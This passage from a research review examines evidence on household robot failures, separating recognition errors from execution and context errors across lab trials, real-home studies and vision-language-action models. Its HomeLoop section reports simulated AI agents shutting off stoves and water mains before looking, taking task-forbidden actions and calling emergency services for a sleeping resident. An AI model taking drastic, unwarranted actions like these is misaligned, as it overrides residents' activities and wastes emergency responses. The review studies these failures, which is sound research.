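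Some of the difference comes from the method. Kuzma and colleagues reviewed 32 episodes in which the baseline reached the placing stage and failed. They blamed a misdetected destination in only three, an unstable placement in eight, and the robot missing the furniture in seven. Yet they also found that replacing true labels with Detic cut the success rate of that stage from 33.0% to 12.7%. Both results can be right, because noisy labels can make a robot wander off or misjudge a surface, and a reviewer will then record a bad placement. Testing with perfect labels captures these indirect effects, which reviewers miss when they assign each failure a single cause.

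The simulator's records had no label for the furniture in five of the 32 episodes, so even the "true" labels had gaps. Melnik and colleagues also found a bathroom sink that the simulator did not classify as a sink.

### Better recovery, similar recognition

Many newer systems check whether their actions succeeded. In *ANCHOR*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one on a four-legged robot with an arm, in a laboratory and a home office it had not seen before. They compared it with an adapted version of OK-Robot that had the same live perception and navigation but attempted each step only once. This comparison reverses the perfect-recognition test by keeping recognition the same and improving the rest of the system.

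ANCHOR derives its picture of the world from the sensors again after every action. Before grasping, it moves the robot's base to a position from which the arm can reach the object. If a grasp fails, it looks and tries again on the spot, and it makes a new plan only if that does not work. Each system had 20 trials at each of three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Adapted OK-Robot | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
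| Object in view and within reach | 80% | 85% |
| Object out of sight | 55% | 75% |
| Object out of sight, and someone moves or hides it | 25% | 55% |
| All 60 trials | 53.3% | 71.7% |

The overall difference of 18 points has a margin of error of about 17, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Success dropped to 55.0% without the recovery steps and to 60.0% without the repositioning. The full system recovered from 20 of the 28 problems it detected.

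Jiang and colleagues argue that such failures come mainly from plans that no longer fit the physical scene, and less from misunderstanding what things are. Their results show that fixing the plans helps, but they do not show that recognition is a small problem. In their breakdown by stage, both the baseline and ANCHOR found the object only 70% of the time. This breakdown cannot cover all 60 trials, because ANCHOR's overall success rate was higher, at 71.7%. Taken at face value, it implies that failing to find the object caused 53% of the baseline's failures and 62% of ANCHOR's. Recognition can account for a larger share of failures as other parts of the robot improve, even if recognition itself gets no worse.

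Jiang and colleagues name two main kinds of remaining failure. The vision-language model sometimes confuses similar-looking objects in clutter, and the depth camera gives inaccurate distances, particularly on reflective surfaces. They do not say how often each occurred.

*UniManip* (2026) does give numbers, mostly for a fixed arm at a table. On its hardest tasks, 40% of attempts failed before any recovery:

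| Cause | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Failed grasp | 16% |
| Motion error | 10% |
| Collision while grasping | 5% |
| Wrong object or place identified | 5% |
| Bad placement | 4% |

Misidentification made up one in eight failures, typically when similar objects stood close together or the request was ambiguous, as with "cup" and "mug". The low share is consistent with the setting, since a tabletop arm does not have to search rooms for objects. The same software on a wheeled robot in an office completed 79% of 80 attempts, but with only four kinds of object (bananas, carrots, grapes and bottles). Grasping was again the weakest stage.

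Searching a whole building for an unfamiliar kind of object is still much harder. *RTNav* (Lee, Zhang and Chen, 2026) ran 3,000 simulated searches for objects from 49 categories held out as new, and the robot succeeded in 44.6% of them. The success rate was 72.3% in single-floor searches for six common kinds of object, but that benchmark also used a different robot and different buildings, so the gap does not isolate the effect of novelty. Of the 49 categories, refrigerators and pianos were among the easier to find, and hangers, blinds and flowerpots were among the harder.

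RTNav uses two models to guard against confident mistakes. A fast detector with a low threshold proposes candidates, and a slower vision-language model checks whether the boxed object is the target. The robot accepts a candidate only if the second model gives "yes" a probability above 90%, and for distant objects it moves closer and repeats the check. On the two benchmarks with common objects, most of the remaining failures were searches that ran out of time. Fewer were stops at the wrong object, which would be a worse failure for a robot fetching medicine.

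Retries help only if the robot detects the failure. *Guardian* (2025) tests a vision-language model that judges whether each step succeeded. The model caught 76% of failed actions overall. It caught 85% of failures in which the robot handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the robot left the right object in the wrong position or state.

As robots get better at recovering from mistakes, final success rates become a weaker measure of recognition, because a robot can pick up the wrong thing, put it back and still finish the task. *VoLo* (2026) therefore counts wrong-object picks and wrong placements as they happen, along with periods when the arm is stuck. Of the 90 episodes it analyses for its own system, 70 included at least one such failure. The system recovered in 38 of those 70, so their errors would not appear in a record of final outcomes alone.

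Even a count of wrong picks leaves out searches where the robot finds nothing. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) divides these by cause: something hides the object, the object is absent, the light is too dim, or the requested name is missing from the robot's label set. Only the missing name is an out-of-vocabulary failure. The benchmark contains 2,200 failed searches, each with a known cause, so it is useful for testing whether a robot can tell the causes apart. But the experimenters created the failures deliberately, so the proportions do not show how often each cause occurs in a home.

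## Failures that no object label would have prevented: Dobb-E and unfamiliar situations

The perfect-recognition test removes recognition errors from a simulated robot. A physical robot comes close to the same condition if someone first shows it, in the home where it will work, the exact object it has to handle and what to do with it. Any remaining failures must have a cause other than an unknown object. Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *On Bringing Robots Home*, tested such a system, Dobb-E, in ten homes in and around New York. They used a Stretch, the same type of robot that OK-Robot used.

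### Teaching each task on the spot

The teaching tool is a $25 reacher-grabber with an iPhone mounted on it. The robot's wrist carries an iPhone in the same position, so pictures from a demonstration closely match the robot's view. Volunteers in 22 New York homes first recorded 13 hours of everyday actions, such as opening drawers and picking things up. The team pretrained a vision network on these recordings, then tested the robot in other homes, none of which were among those 22.

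In each test home, a person demonstrated a task about 24 times, which took five minutes, and the team spent roughly another fifteen adapting the network to it. The adapted network takes one colour picture with its depth readings and outputs the next small movement of the robot's hand, without labelling any object. The robot did not have to search for the target, because the team parked it in front of the target and reset the scene after every attempt.

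The team tried 109 tasks ten times each. The published scores add up to 884 successes in 1,090 attempts, or 81%. In the other 206 attempts, the robot failed with an object it had just been trained on.

### Shadows, reflections and high shelves

Shafiullah and colleagues describe the causes they noticed but do not count failures by cause. This table sorts their main examples by where the trouble lay:

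| Source of the trouble | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Room | The arm cast a strong shadow over an air fryer that was absent from the demonstrations | Failures stopped once the team turned on an overhead light |
| Room | Darkness outside a window gave noisy depth readings behind vertical blinds | 2 of 10, or 10 of 10 without the depth sensor |
| Object | Another air fryer had a shiny handle | 0 of 10 |
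| Object | Knobs turned only if the grip was exactly centred | 13 of 20 over two tasks |
| Robot | The network had no memory, and the shelf to take from looked just like the shelf to put on | 0 of 10, or 7 of 10 with a red book marking the spot |
| Robot | The hand reaches only 1 m high, and a hard pull near that height tips the robot | No count |

The shiny handle caused two problems. The iPhone measures depth with a laser, which works badly on reflective surfaces. The handle also reflected the person during the demonstrations and the robot during the attempts, so the same handle looked different from the pictures the network had learned from.

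A label could have helped indirectly with some of these failures, because software that identified the window or the handle as reflective or transparent could have ignored the depth readings there. But adding an object name such as "air fryer" to a list would not have helped. The label would have had to describe a surface or a lighting condition, and someone would have had to write a rule for handling it.

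The blinds and the shiny handle account for 18 of the 206 failures, and the knobs for another seven. Most of the rest have no published cause, including those on a kettle switch (0 successes in 10 attempts) and a toaster button (1 in 10), so it is impossible to say how much of the 19% failure rate came from rooms, objects or the robot. The 81% success rate also leaves out some failures of this kind. The air fryer in the shadow scored 10 out of 10, which must date from after the team turned on the light, and the shelf task's score comes from the attempts with the red book.

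The robot closed doors, drawers and air fryers in about 97% of attempts but opened the same kinds of object in only about 80%, across about 20 tasks of each type. Closing needs only a push, while opening needs the robot to grip a handle and then pull. Even if the robot identifies a drawer perfectly, its chance of failing still depends on what it has to do with the drawer.

Picking something up and placing it elsewhere was harder still. Shafiullah and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for these tasks, although the seven on their list average 67%. OK-Robot completed 70% of its requests in untidied rooms once it had found the object (101 of 145). The two systems use the same robot but have little else in common, and seven tasks are a small sample, so the similarity between 67% and 70% may be chance. Still, both figures suggest that a Stretch of that period failed about three times in ten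 at moving an object it had already located.

The difference between Dobb-E's 19% failure rate and OK-Robot's 41.5% can't simply be attributed to unknown objects, because Dobb-E did not have to drive anywhere and many of its tasks were as easy as pushing a drawer shut. The team also passed over many tasks that were too high, too heavy or too fiddly for the robot, so the 19% understates how often its physical limits would stop it from doing what an owner wanted.

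Teaching a robot on the spot can also fail because the teacher is inexperienced. In a lab test, two beginners each taught the robot two tasks. The team's own demonstrations of these tasks gave success rates of 100% and 70%. On the first task each beginner taught, the robot succeeded 10% of the time for one and never for the other. On the second task each taught, it succeeded 70% and 90% of the time. Practice evidently helps quickly, but an owner's first lesson would probably fail even if the robot had seen the right object two dozen times.

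### The half-open cabinet

A team at the Toyota Research Institute found much the same pattern four years earlier (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2019, *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes*). The team taught a two-armed robot three long tasks in each of two real homes. One was to drive to the kitchen, take a bottle from the refrigerator and bring it back. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrated each task once. The robot stored pictures from the demonstration and later compared its current view with them to choose its next action and where to put its hands. The team deliberately gave it no list of object categories.

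The robot completed 51 of 60 runs, or 85%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Each task chained together about 45 actions, so a single action went irrecoverably wrong only about 0.4% of the time:

0.996⁴⁵ ≈ 0.83

Bajracharya and colleagues trace all nine failures to two causes but don't say how many belong to each. Sometimes the robot misjudged the exact position of an object or handle, which could make the gripper slip off. Other times it matched its current view to the wrong stored picture because the two looked too similar. For example, it mistook a partly open cabinet for a closed one and performed the wrong action.

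The misjudged handle resembles Dobb-E's trouble with knobs, but the cabinet failure is different. The robot was looking at the right cabinet but mistook its state, which determined what the robot should do. The team had taught it all three states of the door (open, closed and partly open), so this was an ordinary recognition failure. A state that nobody had taught would have been out of vocabulary. Bajracharya and colleagues name this as a key limitation, because someone has to demonstrate and annotate every state that matters. Most kitchens contain dozens of doors, switches, lids and containers, each with at least two states.

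### When the right action depends on the situation

The cabinet, like the inhaler in a toddler's hand, is a case in which every object is familiar but its state or surroundings change what the robot should do. The most detailed recent evidence on such cases comes from simulation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a vision-language model in simulated homes, where it controls a robot and can also read sensors, view cameras, switch appliances and send messages. Many of the 20 tasks start with an alert that could have several causes, and the model has to find out which one applies. A smoke alarm, for example, may mean that a pan is overheating or on fire, that a resident is frying dinner, or that the sensor is faulty.

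HomeLoop's simulator supplies the object labels, so they are always correct, though it withholds the label of anything too small, too hidden or too dark. Recognition is therefore close to perfect, yet the models failed 122 of 240 episodes (six models, 20 tasks, two runs each). In 42 of the failed episodes, the model did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water because of a spilled watering can. In 16, it omitted a required intervention. In others, it left an object in the wrong place or didn't send a necessary message.

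Several models acted before looking. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six, switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, whether the cause was a fire or a resident cooking. In the cooking case, it identified the resident about 15 seconds later. Astra and two other models gave 40 commands to shut off a stove or water main, 39 of them before taking any picture. They had time to look first, since an overheating pan caught fire 170 seconds after the alarm and the three models that did take a picture first typically acted within 25 seconds. The simulated clock stops while a model computes its answer, but even the slowest model's typical 89 seconds of computing would have fitted within the 170 seconds.

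In another test, ElMallah and colleagues withheld the pictures from two models but kept the labels, which name objects and give each person's posture. Astra then passed 9 tasks instead of 12, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, passed 8 instead of 11. With labels alone, Astra called emergency services for someone asleep in bed. The labels recorded that the person was lying down but not what they were lying on. Each model ran only once per condition, so either three-task drop could be due to chance, but the errors are what one would expect when the labels are right and the context is missing.

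The same problem affects written safety rules. ElMallah and colleagues mention an earlier smart-home system with a policy that the water valve must close when a leak sensor is wet. In the notation used earlier for the knife rule, with → for "implies", that is

G (LeakSensorWet → ValveClosed)

In two of HomeLoop's tasks, the sensor reads wet because of a spill or a fault, and closing the valve is the wrong response. With the spill, every name in the rule and every reading is correct, but the rule has no term for the relevant fact, which is where the water came from.

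### The same tasks in ten other homes

ElMallah and colleagues ran most of their tests in one simulated house. They then gave Gemma the same tasks in ten other homes built from real Swiss floor plans, keeping only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Gemma succeeded in 73 of them (42.0%). If it had repeated its main-house result on each task, it would have succeeded in 105 (60.3%).

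Gemma's behaviour changed most strikingly in the cooking task. In the main house, it left the resident's stove on in both runs, but it switched the stove off during cooking in seven of the eight other homes where the team ran the task. The stove, the resident and the alarm were all familiar kinds of thing, and the floor plan should not have affected the decision.

The overall drop of 18 points is less certain than it looks because the 60.3% is based on only one main-house run of each of the 20 tasks. A lucky pass in that run is counted again for every home in which the team repeated the task. Part of the drop also comes from ordinary recognition failures. In two homes, the mug that Gemma had to put away was in a dark office, and the simulator withheld its label. In one of these homes, Gemma ran the detector 31 times before switching on the light. In the other, it never switched on the light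 and missed the mug in all 16 pictures.

HomeLoop's scoring is also debatable, because it counts an interrupted meal and a missed emergency equally as failures, as ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge. Many people would want a robot to turn off the stove when in doubt, since a spoiled dinner is less harmful than a fire. By the usual measure of harm, Gemma's worse failure was making only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made in the main house. But the change in Gemma's behaviour between homes is a problem under any scoring, because a developer who tested only in the main house would have concluded that Gemma does not interrupt people who are cooking.

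Like most of the robot trials, HomeLoop cannot show how often home robots meet unfamiliar situations, because its designers chose how often each alarm would have an innocent cause.

### What trials in real homes record

To learn how often such situations arise, researchers would want a physical robot to operate in an occupied home for weeks and log every closed door, moved chair, visitor, pet and half-finished meal. Few trials have come close to this. Several robots have spent days or weeks in homes, but their logs mostly record what the robots did.

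Gross, Scheidig and colleagues (2019), in *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*, left a companion robot with each of 20 older people in Germany for about a week, totalling 3,063 hours. The robot regularly searched for its user to deliver a reminder or suggest an activity. In the 16 homes where the team analysed these searches, 620 of 798 succeeded (78%), leaving about 11 failures per home. The main reasons were that furniture, such as the back of an armchair, hid the person, or that the person had gone out without the door and motion sensors registering it. A search also counted as unsuccessful if the robot found someone who did not confirm by touching it. The paper does not count these cases separately, so the 178 failures include both searches that missed someone who was home and searches of empty apartments.

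Before the trial, the team removed low obstacles and removed or fastened down carpets with high edges, which reduced the number of awkward situations. Gross and colleagues list moved furniture among the unsolved problems but do not report how often people moved it.

The logs of Hobbit, a robot that could pick things up from the floor, are even harder to interpret. *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials*, by Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, covers three-week trials in 18 homes in Austria, Sweden and Greece. The logs contain 592 commands to pick something up, of which 543 (92%) were marked as cancelled. Some were presumably cancelled because the robot could not identify or grasp the object. But the log also recorded a cancellation when the user gave a new command too soon or the robot left to recharge, and it did not record whether a completed command left the object in the gripper. A software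 fault stopped the logging on 119 of 371 days, and the team recovered data for only 36 of those 119.

One error in the same logs was plainly about context. Hobbit often registered a "come closer" gesture when the user was only reaching for its touchscreen. This happened so often that gestures first appeared to be the users' favourite way of giving commands. Bajones and colleagues discovered the mistake, which could not have been found from the logs alone, because users complained and the team reproduced it in the lab.

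A more recent trial comes closest to giving an error rate. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes four days with a reminder robot in each of eight family homes. The robot photographed the scene and sent the picture to a model to assess whether it was a good time for a reminder. It told one boy off about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend, and gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother. In another home, a closed door led it to complain about mess in a tidy playroom. Members of five of the eight families mentioned that it misread the context or who was present. The robot gave 49 reminders based on what it saw, but there is no count of how many were wrong.

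Five families also said that their routine had changed during the four days. In one, a child fell ill. Another moved dinner to the patio, out of the robot's reach. If such changes happen at a steady rate λ per day that is the same in every home, then

1 − e^(−4λ) = 5/8, so λ ≈ 0.25

or about one change per home every four days. With only eight homes, the true rate could be anywhere from one every two weeks to one every day and a half. The estimate is probably too low, since it counts only changes that someone remembered in an interview and thought worth mentioning. It covers changes of routine and says nothing about pets or appliances.

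Obstacles to movement turn up in nearly every trial. Four of the eight families lost time with the robot because it failed to dock and its battery ran out unnoticed. They blamed some of its navigation failures on moved charging docks and blocked hallways. In *Digital assistive systems to support everyday functioning*, a German study of telepresence robots in stroke patients' homes, one participant's robot could not cross a 2 cm door sill. These failures are easy to notice because the robot stops, whereas a robot that gives the wrong person a reminder keeps running and logs the reminder as delivered.

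Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, call the scarcity of real-world data a major bottleneck for studying how robot failures affect a home, and built a simulator to generate failures instead. The review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that operators log docking success, false speech activations and alert rates. These measures are useful, but none would have revealed the closed playroom door. To reveal it, a log would need to include the image the robot acted on and a later judgement, from someone who was there, of what was actually happening.

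## Comparing familiar and unfamiliar homes and objects in recent general-purpose robots

A researcher can check OK-Robot's requests against its list of names, or give a simulated robot true labels in place of its detector's. Neither method works on a vision-language-action model, which has no list to check and no labels to replace. The researcher can still control what the model trains on. The method is to hold the task fixed, run it with homes or objects that were in the training data and again with ones that were not, and compare the results:

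cost of novelty = success with familiar things − success with unfamiliar things

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot clears the dinner table in 80% of attempts in homes it trained in and in 60% of attempts elsewhere. Its failure rate is then 20% in familiar homes and 40% in new ones, so about half of its failures in new homes come from the home being new, and the rest would have happened anyway.

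The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar homes and objects differs from the gap in a perfect-recognition test. A robot may fail with an unfamiliar kettle because it cannot identify it, or because it cannot grip the odd handle, and the drop includes both kinds of failure. It leaves out failures such as missing a familiar mug behind a fruit bowl, because the robot would miss that mug in a familiar home too.

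Familiar and unfamiliar homes can be compared in two ways. The easier way is to test one model in homes it trained in and in new ones, but the new homes may be harder for other reasons, such as narrower doors or darker rooms. The better way is to test two models in the same home after training only one of them on data from it. This keeps the home fixed but requires more data collection and a second round of training. Homes and objects also need separate tests, because a robot may manage well in an unfamiliar kitchen full of ordinary mugs but fail in a familiar kitchen when it meets an unfamiliar object such as a mandoline.

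### π0.5 and the hundred homes

A test in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) takes the second approach. The company put wheeled robots with arms into homes that were not in the training data and asked them to put away dishes, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. The score was the average share of subtasks completed, so a robot that put four of five dishes in the sink scored 80%.

Given a general command such as "clean the bedroom", the model first outputs a short text instruction ("pick up the pillow"), then turns that text into one second of movement, as 50 joint commands. The text names the object the robot is about to handle. A reviewer measuring recognition could compare it with the video to see whether the arm was reaching for a pillow, but the text would not reveal objects the robot overlooked, such as a plate.

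To measure how much an unfamiliar home reduces performance, the team trained versions of the model on different numbers of environments, plus one version that also trained on data from the test homes. Performance rose steadily with the number of environments. With all of the team's environments, about 100, it came close to that of the version trained on the test homes. By that point, the unfamiliarity of the home reduced performance on these chores only slightly, and most of the remaining mistakes would probably have happened in a familiar home as well.

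The count of 100 homes seems to cover only the places where the company recorded the same type of mobile robot that it tested, about 400 hours of data. The models in the comparison also trained on recordings from fixed robot arms in many other homes, data from other types of robot, and pictures and text from the web, so the comparison does not show that 100 homes are enough to train a household robot. The company measured what these extra sources contributed by leaving them out one at a time.

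It did so in two tests, both in new homes. One used the cleaning chores. In the other, the robot had to put a named object into a drawer, and the objects were of kinds missing from the robot data. The "followed" columns give the share of cases in which the robot's behaviour matched the instruction.

| Left out of training | Cleaning: followed | Cleaning: succeeded | New kinds of object: followed | New kinds of object: succeeded |
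|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Web pictures and text | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Other types of robot | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The 94% for unfamiliar objects and the 83% for familiar ones in the top row come from different tasks. Moving one named object into a drawer is easier than cleaning a room, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how unfamiliar objects affect the robot's performance.

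Comparing results within a column is safer, because the task stays the same. Without the web data, success at cleaning fell by one point and success with new kinds of object fell by 20 points. The web data evidently supplied knowledge of objects that no robot had handled in training, which was hardly needed for the cleaning chores. The data from fixed arms mattered even more. Without it, success with new kinds of object fell by 63 points, although those arms could not move around a room and differed from the robot in the test.

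With all the data included, at most 6% of moves failed because the object was of an unfamiliar kind. This limit is low, but the experimenters chose the objects, which were small enough to fit in a drawer, and named them in the instruction. A robot does not have that help when it must decide on its own whether something on the floor is rubbish or a hearing aid.

### What π0.7 adds

With the later model π0.7, Ai and colleagues extend the claim from new rooms to new appliances and new types of robot. They report that it follows open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry, matching the first attempts of expert operators who did the same job by remote control. This comparison is sensible because there was no folding data from that type of robot to provide a "familiar" case, and the operators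 were also new to folding with it.

They also had the robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance that was new to it. A person can talk the robot through such a task step by step. The team can then train a copy of the model on that coaching to issue the steps itself, so that the robot does the task alone. A robot that needs coaching is not working zero-shot, but the coaching could be valuable data. If the coach speaks only when the robot is stuck, each remark marks a situation its training did not prepare it for, and the number of remarks per hour would be closer to an encounter rate than any success rate is.

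π0.7 can take a picture as part of its instructions as well. A separate image generator, which started from a model trained on web images, draws how the scene should look once the next step is done, and π0.7 moves towards that. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to hold the handle, whereas a picture can show it. In principle a picture could also stand in for a missing name. But the generator works from the same text instruction as the rest of the system, so if that text misnames an object, the picture will probably repeat the mistake.

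Ai and colleagues say that earlier vision-language-action models often struggled even with instructions they had trained on, unless someone tuned them to the task. A robot that fails in a new home might therefore have failed in a familiar one too, and without a familiar case to compare, nobody can tell whether novelty was the cause. The team's training data could help explain such failures, because they include failed attempts and people have labelled the stretches that contain mistakes, such as a missed grasp or a wrong subtask. However, the labels only mark that a mistake occurred, so a count of them would mix execution failures with errors about what to do.

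### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, ran a larger trial in 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on X on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robot to work there without new training. He linked to the company's write-up, "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization", which is named after the neural network that controls the robot. The rules and counts below come from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers.

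The robot had three chores. In the living room, it had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket. For the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. To make the bed, it had to bring two pillows and the duvet's two upper corners to the head of the bed and spread the duvet out. There was no partial credit, so missing one toy meant failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. The robot had one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

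| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Both columns come from models with the same design and task data, tested under the same conditions, but only one was first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr. The company gives the lower total as 9% in its text, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

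The 420 attempts were not quite independent, because each home hosted about 14 of them. The margin of error on the 56% is therefore wider than the roughly five percentage points that independent attempts would give. The gap between the two columns is still far too large to be due to chance.

Adcock and a colleague also stressed that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a robot with only a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Success rates for each home would be much more informative, since an average of 56% could mean that the robot did moderately well in all 30 homes or that it did well in some and very badly in others.

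The totals also depend on how many things had to go right in a row. If the robot had the same chance with every item, its success rates per toy, per towel and per bedding step would be roughly as follows:

0.937¹⁴ ≈ 0.40 (toys)

0.888⁴ ≈ 0.62 (towels)

0.905⁴ ≈ 0.67 (bedding)

Toys had the lowest score per attempt but the highest per item, at about 94%, so the chore was hard mainly because it was long. If some rooms were much harder than others, the true per-item averages would be lower than these estimates.

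### How new the towels were

Nobody had collected data in the 30 homes, and the robot worked with whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces were there. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, which it set aside before the trial. It then had an AI model and a person check that none of these items appeared in the data for the three chores. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them, and rumpled the beds.

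The trial therefore tested new examples of known kinds of object. The robot had trained on folding towels in other places, but it had never seen these towels. This is like the pharmacy changing brands in the inhaler example. No attempt depended on a category that was new to the robot. Because staff chose and placed the objects, the trial doesn't show how often robots meet unfamiliar objects in homes.

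The robot had little need to tell one category from another, either. Figure tuned a separate version of the model for each chore, so the towel version didn't have to decide whether a cloth was a towel, a baby's blanket or a shirt. The stated rule for the living room was that all the toys must be in the basket. A robot that also put in a remote control or a strip of tablets would still have succeeded, though a household would want to know how often that happened.

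The screening also covered only the data for the chores, so "never seen before" describes the homes more accurately than the objects. Index was much larger than the chore data, with more than 16 million videos by its public launch in August, and someone in them may well have folded the same brand of towel. No test chore made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, which shows that Figure did not build the collection around the test. But 1.90% of 16 million videos would be about 300,000. The company filtered the videos before training, so the real number is smaller, though probably still large.

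### What the 56% can be compared with

Both models worked in new homes with new objects, so the increase from 9% to 56% measures what pretraining contributed, not how much performance drops in unfamiliar settings. Some of that contribution may be general skill with cloth and small objects, which would have helped just as much in the places where Figure recorded its task data. To separate this general skill from better handling of unfamiliar homes and objects, the company would have had to run both models where it recorded the task data as well.

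Another of Figure's comparisons is closer to a test of familiar against unfamiliar homes. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), reports that Figure compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02, on the same task. Helix 02 was trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much task data.

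This comparison is encouraging, but it changes both the model and the familiarity of the home. Helix 2.5, an improved model, did about as well in unfamiliar homes as an older model did in familiar ones. If Helix 2.5 had trained in the test homes, it might have scored 60% or 90%, and the effect of novelty is the difference between that unknown score and the 56% it achieved. The trial shows only that novelty could have caused failure in at most 44% of attempts.

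The same gap in the evidence weakens the sharpest criticism of the trial. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports the reactions of two competitors. One of them, Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid robots, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said they proved that robots which learn by imitation cannot generalise. By his definition, a system generalises if it works in a new place every time. But his conclusion would follow only if the robot did much better in homes it knew. A robot that fails 44% of the time everywhere has a reliability problem unrelated to the newness of the home.

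Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. His company competes with Figure and had reported folding 778 of 785 garments correctly, or 99.1%. The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Sunday counted each garment as an attempt, while Figure counted each set of four towels. Counted per towel, Figure's success rate is 89%, still below Sunday's 99.1%, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap. The robots and the laundry also differed.

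Rivière and Denain (2026) also keep the two properties apart in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They assess the evidence on industrial, household and navigation tasks separately for reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new settings, and warn that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may be brittle in use. The Helix trial is stronger evidence about transfer than most demonstrations, but the robot's reliability in the trial was still poor for a machine that works around children.

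Others doubted that the homes were typical. GeekPark's reporter thought the videos looked like 30 well-lit show homes. ifanr's reporter regretted that there were only three chores and pointed out that rented homes may lack the Lego on the carpet and the charging cable down the side of the sofa. This matters for the encounter rate because most odd objects are among the things a family accumulates over ten years, which a rental may not contain even though it has beds and sofas of many shapes.

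Figure had already conceded part of this, writing that the result does not solve the general-purpose humanoid. When Zhao had earlier asked why the previous model handled only plastic tableware, Adcock responded by posting a video of the robot with glass.

The company bases its expectations of future progress on a scaling law. It trained four models, each on twice as much Index data as the last, and found that the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. The first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change. However, a smooth fall in prediction error does not show how many more beds the robot will make, let alone how it will handle a kind of object that was in neither the videos nor the chores.

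### Whether the robot misidentifies things or fumbles them

Figure's counts show that 84 attempts failed with toys, 53 with towels and 46 with beds, but not whether the robot overlooked a toy or dropped it. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a released video in which the robot missed its first grasp at the last object, changed its angle and tried again. In other videos, it stepped back to find a better stance or walked round to the far side of the bed. These are execution errors that the robot corrected, and they appear in the counts as successes.

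Nobody can work out the proportions from the videos, because about four hours of footage is too short to show the whole trial at normal speed. Handling the towels in one demonstration took more than five minutes, and 140 attempts of that length would take nearly 12 hours.

Yu and Qiu (2026) tried to make the division explicitly in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, which tested π0.5 and three other models on four tasks with a cheap tabletop arm. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each task on the arm itself, tuned every model on them, and ran each model 20 times per task, for a total of 320 attempts. The tasks and kinds of object were therefore familiar, as they were for Dobb-E, and only the positions varied. π0.5 did best, with 45 successes in 80 attempts.

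Yu and Qiu labelled the failures. "Grasp instability" means that the arm could not get or keep hold of the object, and a "repetition loop" is the same movement over and over without progress. "State mismatch" means that the robot carried on as though the scene were different from what it was, for example by moving to the box after missing the grasp. These are the counts for π0.5:

| Task | Failed attempts (of 20) | Grasp instability | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Imprecise placement |
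|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort blocks by colour | 18 | 18 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Pack snacks in a box | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Put a pen in a holder | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

The study concludes that execution is the dominant source of failure. It counts the first two labels as execution, which account for 91% of π0.5's failures, and state mismatch as "semantic", which accounts for 46%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because some failures have more than one label. The stated rule was one main label per failure, but the table has 85 labels for 35 failures. In the packing task, all 59 failures across all models have each of the first three labels, so that task cannot distinguish between them.

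State mismatch is also a poor measure of recognition failure. A robot that misses a packet of crisps and moves on to the box with an empty gripper may have identified the crisps correctly but failed to notice that it was not holding them. The scheme also has no separate label for reaching for the wrong block, so that error could be recorded under any of the existing labels.

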